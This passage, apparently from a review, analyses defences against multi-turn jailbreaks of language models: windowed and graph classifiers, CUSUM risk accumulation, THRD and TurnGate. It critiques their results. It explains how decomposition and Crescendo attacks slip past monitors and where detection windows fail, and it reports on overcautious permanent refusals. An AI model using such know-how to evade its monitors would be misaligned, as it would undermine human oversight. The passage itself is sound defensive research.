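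With 24 messages of 256 tokens each, comparing tokens only within their own message takes about 1.6 million comparisons per layer instead of 37.7 million. The second stage adds roughly 150,000 per layer. The drawback is that the classifier cuts every message to 256 tokens and keeps only the latest 24 messages, which would remove most of a many-shot prompt.

The researchers trained the classifier on 98,626 conversations, 49% of them jailbreaks. They labelled a conversation a jailbreak if any of the assistant's answers contained harmful content that the user had obtained through manipulation. The trained classifier judges each conversation up to the user's last message, without seeing the assistant's final answer.

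The test set contained 14,038 other conversations, of which 8,182 were harmless and 5,856 were jailbreaks. About 3,700 of the harmless ones came from real chat logs and dialogues written by volunteers. Another 2,937 came from UltraChat, a collection of machine-written dialogues. The researchers generated about 1,250 more, many of which were structured like attacks, for example by being very long or becoming steadily more technical. They also generated 3,211 of the jailbreaks (55%) and took the rest from published collections.

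The table gives the results in per cent. A "message" here is one contribution by the user or the assistant, so four messages are two exchanges.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four messages only | 36.2 | 88.5 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, full conversation, two of three checks positive | 37.0 | 89.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, full conversation, any of three checks positive | 47.1 | 85.3 | 5.8 |
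| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3 | 90.6 | 5.8 |
| Trained classifier that averages the message summaries | 75.6 | 92.1 | 4.6 |
| Full two-stage classifier | 92.1 | 95.9 | 2.8 |

The two-stage classifier found about 5,390 attacks, missed about 465 and flagged about 230 harmless conversations. Its precision was 95.9%, but 42% of the test conversations were attacks, a far higher share than an operator would expect in real traffic.

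The results for Llama 3.3 70B, which had no special training for the task, are the most useful for judging what history contributes. The extra messages alone made hardly any difference. The model caught 36.2% of attacks when it received only the last four messages and 37.0% when it received the full conversation and two of three checks had to agree, with nearly the same false-positive rate. The two versions also used different instructions, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of history.

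A classifier trained on the task did much better even when it only averaged the message summaries, which discards their order. Replacing the average with the second network raised recall by another 16.5 percentage points and lowered the false-positive rate. Both versions had the same first stage and training data, so this is good evidence that the relations between messages contain information that an average loses.

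Hu and colleagues also removed parts of the second network. When it couldn't access individual tokens, recall stayed high at 90.8%, but the false-positive rate rose from 2.8% to 5.1%. They attribute this rise to the similarity between escalating attacks and tutorials, which both move from simple questions to detailed ones. The wording helps to tell them apart. When the network couldn't compare summaries with one another, recall dropped to 78.3%.

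The lead over Claude Opus 4.7 is harder to interpret because the two-stage classifier had trained on the same broad types of attack that appeared in the test, including rare ones such as a single harmful message inserted late in a harmless conversation. The researchers removed test conversations whose opening or closing messages matched the training set. This prevents direct copying, but machine-written conversations can still share a style. A small specialised classifier can evidently beat a large general model on familiar types of attack. Hu and colleagues leave robustness against adaptive attackers for future work.

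In an analysis of 1,000 conversations, the classifier placed about 40% of its attention weight on the first three messages of harmless conversations, but shifted more of it to later messages in jailbreaks. Length may explain part of this difference, because many of the generated attacks had 15 or more messages.

### Keeping only the user's messages

*Defensive M2S* (Hyunjun Kim, 2026) shortens the input by deleting the assistant's answers and listing the user's messages in a single prompt. The bank example would become four lines, from the question about login warnings to the request for a shorter, more urgent text. In Kim's main test, this reduced the average input for Qwen3Guard from 3,231 tokens to 173.

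The method also reduces the compute needed for training. A developer training a guard model that can step in at any point would normally include every partial version of each conversation, and may first have to generate the assistant's answers. For a conversation of ten exchanges with 100 tokens per message, Kim calculates 21,000 tokens for the usual procedure and 1,000 for the list. For the actual training set of 779 conversations, the totals were 15.7 million and 169,000 tokens.

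Kim fine-tuned three guard models on full conversations and on three list formats, then tested them on the 2,037 attacks in the SafeDialBench benchmark. The table gives recall in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Guard model | Full conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Layout like program code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1 | 24.1 | 24.5 | 17.2 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0 | 67.6 | 87.8 | 82.9 |
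| Qwen3Guard | 54.9 | 93.8 | 33.6 | 30.6 |

The headline result, a rise in Qwen3Guard's recall from 54.9% to 93.8% with a bulleted list, is fragile. Replacing the bullets with numbers, without changing the content, reduced recall to 33.6%. The list did worse than the full conversation in the other eight combinations of model and list format. The successful combination also used different random seeds from all the others, and its comparison figure was exactly 54.9% in each of three training runs, which is odd for separately trained models.

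The main benchmark measured only recall, so a guard model that flagged more of everything would also have scored higher. Kim reports false alarms for a smaller set of 102 attacks and 93 harmless conversations. On that set, Llama Guard 3 with a bulleted list caught 98% of attacks and flagged one of the harmless conversations (1.1%). This result did not transfer to the main benchmark, where the same guard model and format caught only 24.1% of attacks.

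Deleting the answers also removes evidence, so the method can miss a model that has begun to comply, as Kim acknowledges. It may work particularly badly against Crescendo attacks, because the list would contain a request to expand on the model's last paragraph but not the paragraph itself.

### Turning the conversation into a graph

G-Guard, the classifier proposed by Huang and colleagues, uses a graph to track what the messages refer to. It extracts the things each user message mentions, such as a company or a data breach, and the relations between them. The things become points in the graph and the relations become links. The message itself becomes another point, linked to everything it mentions. If a later message mentions the same breach, the graph connects the two messages through it. A graph neural network, which passes information along these links, then classifies the newest message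 as harmful or harmless.

G-Guard also compares the conversation with a store of short questions already labelled harmful or harmless. It adds the most similar question to the graph as another point, along with its label. In a long conversation, G-Guard keeps only the parts of the graph connected to the messages it rates as most relevant. Huang and colleagues concede that this can discard important context when harmful intent is spread over many turns.

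The results vary widely between test sets. G-Guard reached 100% accuracy on attacks derived from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. But each detector's accuracy was identical to its recall on this set, which implies that the set contained no harmless questions, so a detector that flags everything would also have scored 100%.

About half the questions in the set derived from JailbreakBench, a similar collection, were harmless. On this set, G-Guard had a recall of 79% and a precision of 75%, which implies that it flagged about 26% of the harmless questions. Its accuracy was 76% with the labelled question from the store, but only 53%, close to chance, without it.

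So on this set, most of the improvement came from the lookup and very little from the graph alone. The store's questions came from HarmBench, JailbreakBench and ChatGPT, which were also the sources of the test attacks, so the lookup may sometimes have found the exact question an attack was built from. One automated method produced all the attacks, and the researchers say performance against new types of attack is uncertain.

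### How much history is needed?

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) studied this question from the attacker's side in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*. They removed the earliest messages from recorded multi-turn attacks and sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation. The target model wrote new answers, and a judge scored how far the attack got.

If the original attack reached a score of *v*, and a replay of its last *k* messages reached *v*ₖ, the "effective horizon" is the smallest *k* for which

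*v*ₖ ≥ *v* − *ε*

where *ε* is a small permitted loss. An attack of five messages with an effective horizon of two works about as well when the attacker sends only the last two. Dividing the horizon by the original length, here 2/5, allows comparisons between attacks of different lengths.

The researchers tested two automated attack methods on 200 harmful goals, with at most five turns per attack. Successful attacks of three or more turns had an average ratio of about 0.5 to 0.6. For successful two-turn attacks, the average was 0.73 with one method and 0.68 with the other. A two-turn attack can only have a ratio of 0.5 or 1, so the last message alone was enough in about 54% and 64% of them, respectively. In a larger run with 1,500 goals, 111 attacks succeeded on the fifth turn. Their average ratio was 0.51, so the last two or three messages were enough on average.

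This suggests that a monitor that reads only the last few exchanges would often have a complete, working attack in its input, which is consistent with the finding that Llama 3.3 70B did about as well with four messages as with the full conversation. But Wei and colleagues measured what a model needs in order to comply, and a classifier may need different information to recognise an attack. Messages that didn't help the attack succeed can still be useful evidence. If a user has asked for the same thing in four ways and been refused each time, a replay may show that the failed attempts were unnecessary, but those attempts are what would lead a monitor to flag the conversation.

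Some attacks also need their full history, which the averages don't show. A monitor that sees only half the conversation would miss part of the set-up for these attacks. The effective horizon is probably somewhat underestimated, because a model's answers vary between runs and taking the shortest successful replay favours short ones that worked by luck. The researchers suggest repeating the replays to get more reliable estimates.

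In a separate experiment, Wei and colleagues retrained TurnGate, a monitor that decides after each turn whether to let the conversation continue. The training signal for an early decision normally includes the rewards for all later ones, but they limited it to between zero and six later turns. Once they had chosen a suitable threshold for each version, performance hardly differed, with a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points. All versions read the same dialogue, so this result about training does not justify giving the monitor less to read.

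Attacks of at most five turns are also a weak basis for choosing a window for real conversations, which can run to dozens of messages. Decomposition attacks are a particular problem because the median attack in the collection that Pramod and colleagues used has seven requests, and a window of three user messages would contain fewer than half of them.

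## Can risk be added up from turn to turn?

A monitor that reads only a short window misses the early steps of a long decomposition attack, while rereading the whole conversation at every turn takes more and more compute. A monitor can avoid both problems by scoring each turn as it arrives, keeping only a running total, and stopping the conversation when the total reaches a threshold. In principle, several mildly suspicious turns can then trigger an alarm that none of them would trigger alone. Tests of this idea have had very mixed results, and the quality of the scores seems to matter more than the method of combining them.

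### The CUSUM rule

The classic method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. After turn *i*, the total is

*G*ᵢ = max(0, *G*ᵢ₋₁ + *ℓ*ᵢ)

with *G*₀ = 0. The increment *ℓ*ᵢ is positive if the turn looks more like part of an attack and negative if it looks more like harmless use.

In the standard version, each turn adds a log-likelihood ratio to the total. The operator works out how common the turn's suspicion score is among attack turns and among harmless turns, divides the first frequency by the second and takes the natural logarithm. A score twice as common in attack turns adds 0.69, one half as common subtracts 0.69, and one equally common in both adds nothing.

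The table shows three invented conversations with a threshold of 2.

| Conversation | Increments | Running total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.9, 1.7, 2.4 | Stops at turn 3 |
| B | 0.2, −0.3, 0.4, 1.8 | 0.2, 0, 0.4, 2.2 | Stops at turn 4 |
| C | 0.1, −0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.1, 0, 0.2, 0.5 | Never stops |

In conversation A, every turn scores below 1, so the alarm goes off only because the scores are added up. In conversation B, nearly all the evidence comes from the fourth turn, which already contains the harmful request, so a filter that read only that message might have done as well. Conversation C could be an ordinary chat or a decomposition attack in which every request looks harmless, and the rule treats both the same way because their scores are similar.

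The reset to zero stops a user from offsetting a later attack with earlier harmless turns. Without it, 20 harmless turns at −0.3 each would bring the total to −6, and an attack that began afterwards would have to add 8 points to reach the threshold instead of 2.

Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that, when false alarms are rare, essentially no other rule with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case detection delay than CUSUM. This guarantee requires the increments to average below zero in harmless conversation and above zero once an attack has begun. The original proof also assumes that successive observations are independent, which is doubtful for a conversation in which each message responds to the last.

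Even when the condition holds, the best possible rule may be slow. If attack turns add 0.1 on average, the total takes about 20 turns to reach 2. For the total to reach 2 within four turns, attack turns have to add about 0.5 each.

### A test on 6,000 attacks

Pratap and colleagues, whose audit also covered the single-message defences, ran a CUSUM monitor on 6,000 four-turn decomposition attacks, 1,000 against each of six models. The attacks succeeded in 2,526 cases (42.1%). The monitor raised an alarm in 829 conversations, but only 306 of those were successful attacks, giving a recall of 12.1% and a precision of 36.9%.

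The table sets the results, in per cent, beside the earlier ones for single-message attacks.

| Model | Single-message attacks that succeeded, no defence | Four-turn attacks that succeeded, monitor running | Four-turn attacks with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 75.7 | 12.7 |
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 56.1 | 7.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 34.9 | 17.9 |
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 21.0 | 26.8 |
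| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 5.0 | 0.6 |

Four models had refused every single-message attack, but 5% to 76% of the four-turn attacks on them succeeded. An operator who chose DeepSeek-R1 for its perfect single-message record would have picked the weakest model of the six. The two sets of attacks differed in more than the number of turns, so the table can't isolate the effect of splitting up a request. The audit also has no four-turn run without the monitor, so it doesn't show how many attacks the monitor prevented.

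The audit's false-positive figures come from failed attacks, because the test included no harmless conversations. Pratap and colleagues report that the monitor flagged 523 of 3,474 "clean" conversations, or 15.1%, and conclude that it raised alarms slightly more often on clean conversations than on successful attacks. But all 3,474 were attacks that failed, so each of those flags correctly identified an attacker. If an alarm ended the conversation, as the rule prescribes, some of these attacks may have failed because of it.

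The monitor flagged 13.8% of all attacks, successful or not, which is still poor. The false-positive rate for ordinary users is unknown. The 36.9% precision measures only the share of flagged attacks that succeeded.

The results also pool two scorers. A keyword search scored the turns in half the conversations, and a language model scored them in the other half. A keyword search is likely to miss politely worded requests, so it may have lowered the average. If it caught nothing and the successful attacks were evenly split between the halves, the language model caught 306 of about 1,263, or 24%, which is roughly its best case under an even split. Pratap and colleagues call separate figures for the two scorers the most important follow-up.

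Pratap and colleagues also chose CUSUM themselves. They set out to test another group's monitor, which rereads the conversation so far after each turn and decides whether to halt. The published design does not specify how evidence should add up. That monitor had stopped 93% of attacks on its developers' own benchmark. Pratap and colleagues suggest that it did better there because the individual requests looked more suspicious, but the change of method may also be a reason. They describe their monitor as inspecting the whole conversation, but they also say that a turn-level scorer produces the increments it adds up. If the scorer rated each turn by itself, their version lost the context that the original design relied on.

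They explain the failure by saying that decomposition keeps every turn polite, so the scores never drift upwards and CUSUM has nothing to add up. This is plausible, and they predicted it before they looked at the data. But their evidence is the low number of alarms, which a small upward drift would also produce. For example, four turns that each add 0.3 reach a total of only 1.2.

The paper also describes the alarm rate as anti-correlated with the models' vulnerability, because the monitor flagged Gemma 4 about twice as often as DeepSeek-R1. But across all six models the correlation is about +0.1, so alarm rate and vulnerability are practically unrelated. An operator still couldn't use the number of alarms to judge how often attacks on a model succeeded.

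### The same rule with better scores

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with CUSUM. Its monitor feeds the conversation so far through Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and a small network converts the model's activations into a risk score *r* between 0 and 1. Earlier turns can therefore raise the score of a request that looks harmless by itself.

The software converts each turn's score *r* to log-odds, log(*r*/(1 − *r*)), subtracts the average for harmless conversations, and adds the result to a running total. Suppose harmless turns typically score 0.05, or −2.9 in log-odds. A turn that scores 0.12, or −2.0 in log-odds, adds about 0.9 to the total, although a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would ignore it. Three such turns would push the total past a threshold of 2.

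On three collections of multi-turn attacks, the monitor had false-positive rates of 6.6% to 8.0% and an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.92. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless conversation; 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Five guard models that judged each turn separately had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.82. The harmless conversations covered the same topics as the attacks, so recognising a dangerous subject was not enough to tell them apart.

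The system's results depend on a simulation as well as on CUSUM. When the total comes close to the threshold, the software simulates how the conversation might continue with typical attack messages and with typical harmless ones, and it can raise an alarm if the two outcomes differ enough. When Yan and colleagues removed parts of the system, they found that CUSUM mainly reduced false alarms, while the simulation mainly made alarms earlier. They trained and tested on different portions of the same three collections, so the test was easier than detecting an unfamiliar kind of attack.

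If exactly the harmless average is subtracted each turn, even a harmless conversation will eventually cross any threshold if it runs long enough. Harmless increments then average zero, and because the reset keeps the total from falling below zero, chance fluctuations slowly push it up. The usual remedy is to subtract somewhat more than the harmless average, but this slows the response to real attacks. Attacks in one of the collections averaged about nine turns, and tests of that length would hardly reveal the problem.

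### Scoring the history separately

THRD, the defence proposed by Ma and colleagues, combines three judgments by a language model. One rates the newest message from 1 to 5, another decides whether the conversation so far shows malicious intent, and the last decides whether the protected model's answer might help someone do harm. The software calculates

*F* = *R* + (1 − (*R* − 1)/4) × *H*

where *R* is the rating of the newest message and *H* combines the other two judgments from the previous turn. *H* is zero if neither found a problem. If *F* has not fallen over three consecutive turns, the software adds a fixed penalty.

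The model answers normally up to an *F* of 2, answers under extra safety instructions between 2 and 3.5, and refuses above 3.5. After one refusal, it refuses everything else in that conversation.

In the earlier bank example, the request for a shorter, more urgent text might get an *R* of 1. With no suspicious history, *F* is also 1 and the model answers normally. With an *H* of 2 (an invented value), *F* is 3 and the model answers cautiously. For a message with an *R* of 3, *F* would rise from 3 to 4, enough for a refusal. The model refuses messages rated 4 or 5 whatever the history, so *H* matters only for lower-rated ones.

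Although Ma and colleagues describe this as risk accumulation, *F* is not a running total. Earlier scores affect it only through the penalty for a rising trend. Earlier turns otherwise count because the language model rereads the text at every turn to judge the history.

THRD was tested on two small open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, against two automated multi-turn attacks. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, the attack and the set of harmful requests. With THRD, they succeeded 0.2% to 4.0% of the time. A comparison defence that checked each turn separately let through 24% to 67% of attempts using the more effective attack.

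Ma and colleagues then removed parts of THRD and repeated this attack on Llama 3 8B.

| Version | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No defence | 86.7 |
| Rating of the newest message only | 33.3 |
| Without the judgment of the history | 26.1 |
| Without the rating of the newest message | 25.4 |
| Without the judgment of the answer | 17.1 |
| Without permanent refusal | 5.2 |
| Complete THRD | 1.6 |

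Judging the newest message alone stopped more than half of the attacks that would have succeeded, and judging the history and the answer as well stopped nearly all the rest. The formula for combining the judgments made little difference. The researchers tried seven, including a weighted sum and taking the larger value, and the attack success rate stayed below 2% with all of them. Shuffling the earlier turns before the language model read them raised the success rate from 0.7% to 1.3% on one model and from 0.8% to 1.2% on the other, so most of the evidence was in the content of the turns rather than their order.

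Sheta and Masoudi found that their detector separated attacks from harmless conversations better with a short window than with the full history. Even with the short window, successful Crescendo attacks were hard to distinguish from harmless conversations.

The risk from the attacks in the THRD test was also relatively easy to add up from turn to turn. The share of conversations with a risk score above 4 rose from 69% on the second turn to 92% on the fourth, an upward drift that seemed to be missing in the audit. The two studies used different models, attacks and scorers, so it isn't clear which of these caused the contrast. Ma and colleagues expect more difficulty with attacks that spread the harmful intent over many more turns.

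THRD is slow. On a single consumer graphics card, its checks took about 15 seconds per turn with Qwen and 22 seconds with Llama, and most of that time was spent judging the conversation history. A running total should avoid this delay, but THRD rereads the conversation each turn.

On XSTest, a set of safe requests that sound suspicious, THRD raised refusals by 2.8 percentage points on each model, to 12.4% and 18.8%. These requests are all single messages, so how often THRD would misjudge a long, harmless conversation remains untested. That error would be more serious because the refusal would be permanent.

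### Tracking signals instead of text

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, propose a framework called Conversational Risk Accumulation that calculates three numbers after each turn. Drift measures how far the conversation has moved from its opening subject. Information build-up measures how much the assistant has disclosed about each person, organisation or place, with more weight for sensitive details. To make near-complete profiles count for more, the formula squares the share of details disclosed, so half a profile counts as a quarter. The compliance trend measures whether refusals have become rarer over the last few turns. The default risk score is

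0.35 × drift + 0.45 × information build-up + 0.20 × compliance trend

Mishra and colleagues built a test set of 1,200 machine-written conversations, each with eight user messages. For each type of attack, they included the same number of harmless conversations on similar topics. The weighted sum did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.60. At a threshold chosen to catch 90% of attacks, it flagged two thirds of the harmless conversations.

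The information measure has a basic flaw, which showed up in attacks where the user collects facts about a private person bit by bit. These attacks used invented people, while their harmless counterparts were about historical figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing. The software recognised more names in the harmless conversations, so the measure tended to rank them as more dangerous, with an AUROC of 0.16. The compliance trend rests on an equally weak measurement, which uses keywords to detect refusals. On 200 test turns, its labels agreed with those of the guard model Llama Guard 3 only 11.5% of the time.

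A small neural network given the three signals and a few other features at each turn reached an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword the templates behind the conversations, the AUROC fell to 0.83, so part of the network's success had come from recognising stock phrases. A variant trained to ignore differences between types of attack scored 0.92 on both the original and reworded versions. Neither network reliably detected types of attack missing from its training data. On the original test set, the basic network had an AUROC of 0.45 for one unfamiliar type and 0.00 for the other, where it rated every harmless conversation as riskier than every attack.

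Mishra and colleagues also ran the networks on about 1,000 ordinary chats from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations. After training on three types of attack, the basic network flagged 20% of the chats and the variant flagged none. After training on five types, the results depended almost entirely on the threshold.

| Network | Threshold | Ordinary chats flagged | Test attacks caught |
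|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.509 | 80% | 90% |
| Basic | 0.774 | At most 5% | 64% |
| Variant | 0.476 | 100% | 90% |
| Variant | 0.492 | 0% | 100% |

The researchers recommend the last setting for deployment, but their results give little reason for confidence in it. They chose the threshold on the same 1,000 chats they used to report the false-positive rate. One threshold flags all of those chats and another, only 0.016 away, flags none. The chats' scores must therefore all fall within that narrow range, so a slight change in the traffic could invalidate the result.

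The last two rows also contradict each other. Raising a threshold can't make a detector catch more attacks in the same test set, yet the share caught rises from 90% to 100%. One of the figures must be wrong or come from different data.

The networks did rank attacks well in a further test with 750 human-written attacks and 222 ordinary chats, all three user messages long. The variant reached an AUROC of 0.93 and the basic network 0.92. But good ranking is of limited use to an operator who doesn't know where to set the threshold. At the threshold carried over from the machine-written conversations, the basic network caught only 21% of the attacks while flagging 1.8% of the chats.

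Guard models that read the full text can be very accurate. On the same human-written attacks, the smallest Qwen3Guard model had an AUROC of 0.997, although a small version of Llama Guard 3 reached only 0.70. The main argument for tracking signals is therefore that it saves computing time, but that argument is weak too. In the researchers' own timings for conversations of eight user messages, calculating the three signals took 73 milliseconds per turn, while Llama Guard 3 took 84 milliseconds to read the entire conversation. Qwen3Guard was slower, at about 1.2 seconds.

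### Conversation length can pass for detection

Mishra and colleagues made all their test conversations equally long to avoid a defect in an existing collection, CoSafe. In their version of CoSafe, every gradual attack had three user messages and all the other conversations had one, so a program that only counted messages would have achieved a perfect AUROC of 1.

Running scores are especially prone to measuring a conversation's length instead of its risk. If harmless turns add 0.05 on average, the total reaches 2 after about 40 turns, whatever the topic. Such a monitor appears to work well in a test where the attacks are longer than the harmless chats, but in real use it would flag people for having long conversations.

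In *PsychoPass*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) measured how large the effect can be. They generated 7,525 Crescendo attacks of up to eight turns each on four models. Software converted each message into a list of numbers, making each conversation a path through a mathematical space. They described each path by features such as its total length, its average step and how directly it moved from start to finish, then trained simple classifiers to predict from these features whether the attack had succeeded.

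The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991. But successful attacks ended after 3.3 turns on average, while every failed attack used all eight, so the number of turns was almost enough to tell them apart. Removing the number of turns from the features changed nothing, because a path with more steps is also longer and the classifiers used its length instead.

To make the comparison fair, Ozmen and Majumdar kept only conversations with at least six turns and cut them all to six. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. Precision was around 30%, compared with 22% for random flagging.

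They also estimated how much of the original result came from length. If the features follow bell curves with equal spread and length is independent of the other features within each group, an AUROC corresponds to a distance *d* between the groups:

*d* = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The two AUROCs give distances of 3.35 and 0.74. Squared distances add under these assumptions, so the shape of the path accounts for 0.74²/3.35², or about 5%, of the squared distance, and length accounts for the other 95%. These percentages depend on the idealised model, but the drop in AUROC does not.

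The remaining signal appeared with two very different ways of converting text into numbers and across ten random splits of the data. On the same six-turn conversations, the guard model Llama Guard 4 had an AUROC of only 0.57.

However, the equal-length comparison covered only the slowest 12% of successful attacks, about 640 of roughly 5,240, which lasted six turns or more. Both groups also consisted entirely of attacks, so the classifiers learned to predict which attacks would work. Ozmen and Majumdar did not test whether the same features could distinguish an attacker from an ordinary user.

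## At which turn should a monitor step in?

A running score can cross its threshold well before or well after the conversation becomes dangerous. Suppose a user asks how websites protect cryptocurrency payments, then how such a site checks that a transaction is genuine, and finally how to imitate all this on a fake site that steals people's coins. Web developers have ordinary reasons to ask the first two questions, so a monitor that steps in there will stop many of them. If it steps in after the third answer, the user already has the instructions.

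Most researchers count an attack as caught no matter when in the conversation the monitor raised the alarm. In 2026, two groups built test sets that also mark when the conversation turned harmful, and their monitors were much worse at timing the alarm than at detecting the attack.

### Stopping at the last missing piece

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, argue that a monitor should stop a conversation at the earliest turn where delivering the model's draft answer would complete what a harmful act needs. Their monitor, TurnGate, reads the conversation so far, the newest message and the draft. It then either passes the draft on to the user or replaces it with a refusal. For a harmful goal *g*, the "closure turn" is

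*t*\* = the smallest *t* for which Suff(*x*ₜ, *g*) = 1

where *x*ₜ is everything TurnGate reads at turn *t*, and Suff equals 1 if that information would let a capable person achieve *g*. If this never happens, *t*\* is infinite and the right decision is to pass every answer.

The closure turn depends on the model's answers as well as the user's questions. If the model replies to the last question with general advice, the user still lacks the final piece and the monitor has nothing to stop. THRD judges each answer only after delivery. Ma and colleagues reason that the judgment can wait until the next turn because a single partly helpful answer is rarely a complete violation. That is reasonable for the early pieces of an attack, but it is a turn too late for the last piece unless one of THRD's other checks has already stopped the message.

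In use, TurnGate has no access to *g*. By definition, only a thief's conversation has a closure turn, but the monitor has to treat a developer who sends the same messages identically. A professional who needs the complete set for legitimate work will therefore get everything except the last piece.

The closure turn is also sometimes debatable. In the earlier bank example, the sample warning the user gets on the third turn might already work as a phishing email, and the fourth turn only makes it more urgent. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who already knows some of the pieces needs fewer answers, and they treat their labels as estimates.

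The conversations with a marked closure turn came from an automated attacker that pursued 400 harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity in conversations with GPT-5.2. The attacker tried several next questions and followed the most promising one. When GPT-5.2 refused or said nothing useful, the attacker returned to an earlier point and took another branch. The search ended when a judge model decided that the attacker had enough information, and that turn was marked as the closure turn. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked that the information was sufficient at that turn and insufficient one turn earlier.

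Twenty searches per goal produced 8,000 attack conversations. The same program also asked 400 harmless questions with similar technical vocabulary, continuing until it got full answers, which produced 8,000 harmless conversations. Both kinds end in a thorough answer on a sensitive subject, so a monitor can't distinguish them by topic or level of detail alone.

TurnGate is a version of Qwen3 4B, a small open model, trained in two stages. It first learned to reproduce the correct decision at each turn, then trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and penalties. It was rewarded for passing an answer before the closure turn and for blocking at the closure turn. It was penalised for letting the closure turn through, blocking a harmless conversation or blocking an attack too early. The penalty for blocking an attack early could shrink as the closure turn approached.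 In one version, it is proportional to 1 − *t*/*t*\*, where *t* is the current turn and *t*\* is the closure turn. If the closure turn is 4, the penalty for blocking at turn 1 is three times the penalty at turn 3.

The table gives the results in per cent on conversations from goals and questions that were not in the training data. The first three columns of figures cover attacks.

| Monitor | Blocked at the closure turn | Blocked too early | Missed | Harmless conversations blocked |
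|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 99.8 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 12.0 | 9.2 | 78.8 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5.2, conversation and draft | 13.9 | 7.3 | 78.7 | 17.4 |
| GPT-5.2, user's messages only | 29.2 | 29.6 | 41.2 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained with one label per conversation | 28.2 | 62.9 | 8.9 | 39.1 |
| TurnGate after the first stage | 34.3 | 27.8 | 37.9 | 16.0 |
| TurnGate | 41.4 | 40.9 | 17.7 | 16.6 |

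TurnGate stopped 82.3% of the attacks in time, about half of them at exactly the right turn. GPT-5.2 with the same input blocked a similar share of harmless conversations but stopped only 21.2% of the attacks, so TurnGate's advantage comes from its training. Training with one label per conversation instead produced a monitor that missed few attacks but usually stepped in too early and blocked 39.1% of the harmless conversations.

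Shen and colleagues credit the second training stage with more accurate timing, but that is only part of what changed. The share of attacks stopped rose by 20.2 percentage points, 7.1 from blocks at the closure turn and 13.1 from earlier blocks. The partial credit they award for early blocks implies that the average one came slightly less than halfway to the closure turn. TurnGate had evidently learned to block on weaker evidence, but it blocked hardly any more harmless conversations than before, so it had not simply become more likely to block in general.

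Blocking early harms only innocent users, who often ask the same opening questions as attackers. Shen and colleagues describe a harmless three-turn conversation about the sociology of cross-border drug trafficking, which ends with a question about gaps in enforcement. TurnGate allowed the whole conversation. Qwen3Guard blocked the first turn. GPT-5.2 blocked the second turn when given only the user's messages, and the third when given the conversation and draft. The researchers chose this case to illustrate the problem, so it isn't evidence of how common such errors are.

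A false-positive rate of 16.6% would be far too high for ordinary traffic, but the harmless conversations in this test were deliberately difficult. A more serious doubt is whether the results hold for other subjects. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50.3% of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% for a version trained on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity version missed 41.2% of chemistry attacks and blocked 26.1% of harmless chemistry conversations, compared with 11.8% and 2.6% for the chemistry version. One automated method generated all the attacks in the main test, and Shen and colleagues warn that TurnGate may have learned some patterns specific to that method.

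### A window instead of a single turn

When a language model works as an agent, calling tools such as email or a web browser, harm can build up over dozens of steps. Pramod and colleagues therefore mark a "harm window" in each recorded run. The window starts at *E*, the first message in which the agent commits to doing anything harmful. It ends at *O*ₑₓₑ꜀, the tool call that begins to carry out the overall goal, or the message announcing that goal if no tool call follows. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls within this window, including either endpoint.

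In one worked example, a user splits the theft of company data into small requests, with unrelated harmless ones in between. The agent drafts a phishing email at message 14. At message 25 it commits to sending the email, which opens the window for the monitor to step in. It then collects passwords and logs in. At message 67 it commits to sending the stolen data to the attacker, and the window closes at message 68, when a tool call sends the data. A flag on message 1 would be much too early, and one on message 71 too late.

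The decomposition half of the benchmark contains 582 harmful runs, 583 harmless ones and 582 versions of the harmful runs with unrelated requests mixed in. The monitors are language models that rate suspicion from 1 to 10. The table shows four of them, all running on the open model Gemma 4 26B and each set to flag at most 10% of harmless runs. Figures are percentages of harmful runs.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Flagged at any point | First flag inside the window |
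|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's newest message | The action in it | 78.4 | 33.4 |
| Full history | The purpose of all the requests together | 95.6 | 16.6 |
| Full history | The agent's current action | 94.3 | 43.3 |
| Quotes that a first model extracts from the history | The evidence in the quotes | 93.2 | 49.5 |

The second monitor is the best of the four by the usual measure but the worst at timing. Its first flag fell inside the window in at most 16.6% of harmful runs at any threshold that met the cap. For all four monitors, nearly all the badly timed flags came before the window opened.

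Part of that 16.6% comes from the scoring rule. The second monitor also rates the user's messages, and most of its early flags fell on the request immediately before the agent's first harmful commitment. An operator would usually want an alarm then, because the agent has not yet done anything harmful. After correcting for this, Pramod and colleagues found that the monitor's timing was about as good as that of the version that judges actions.

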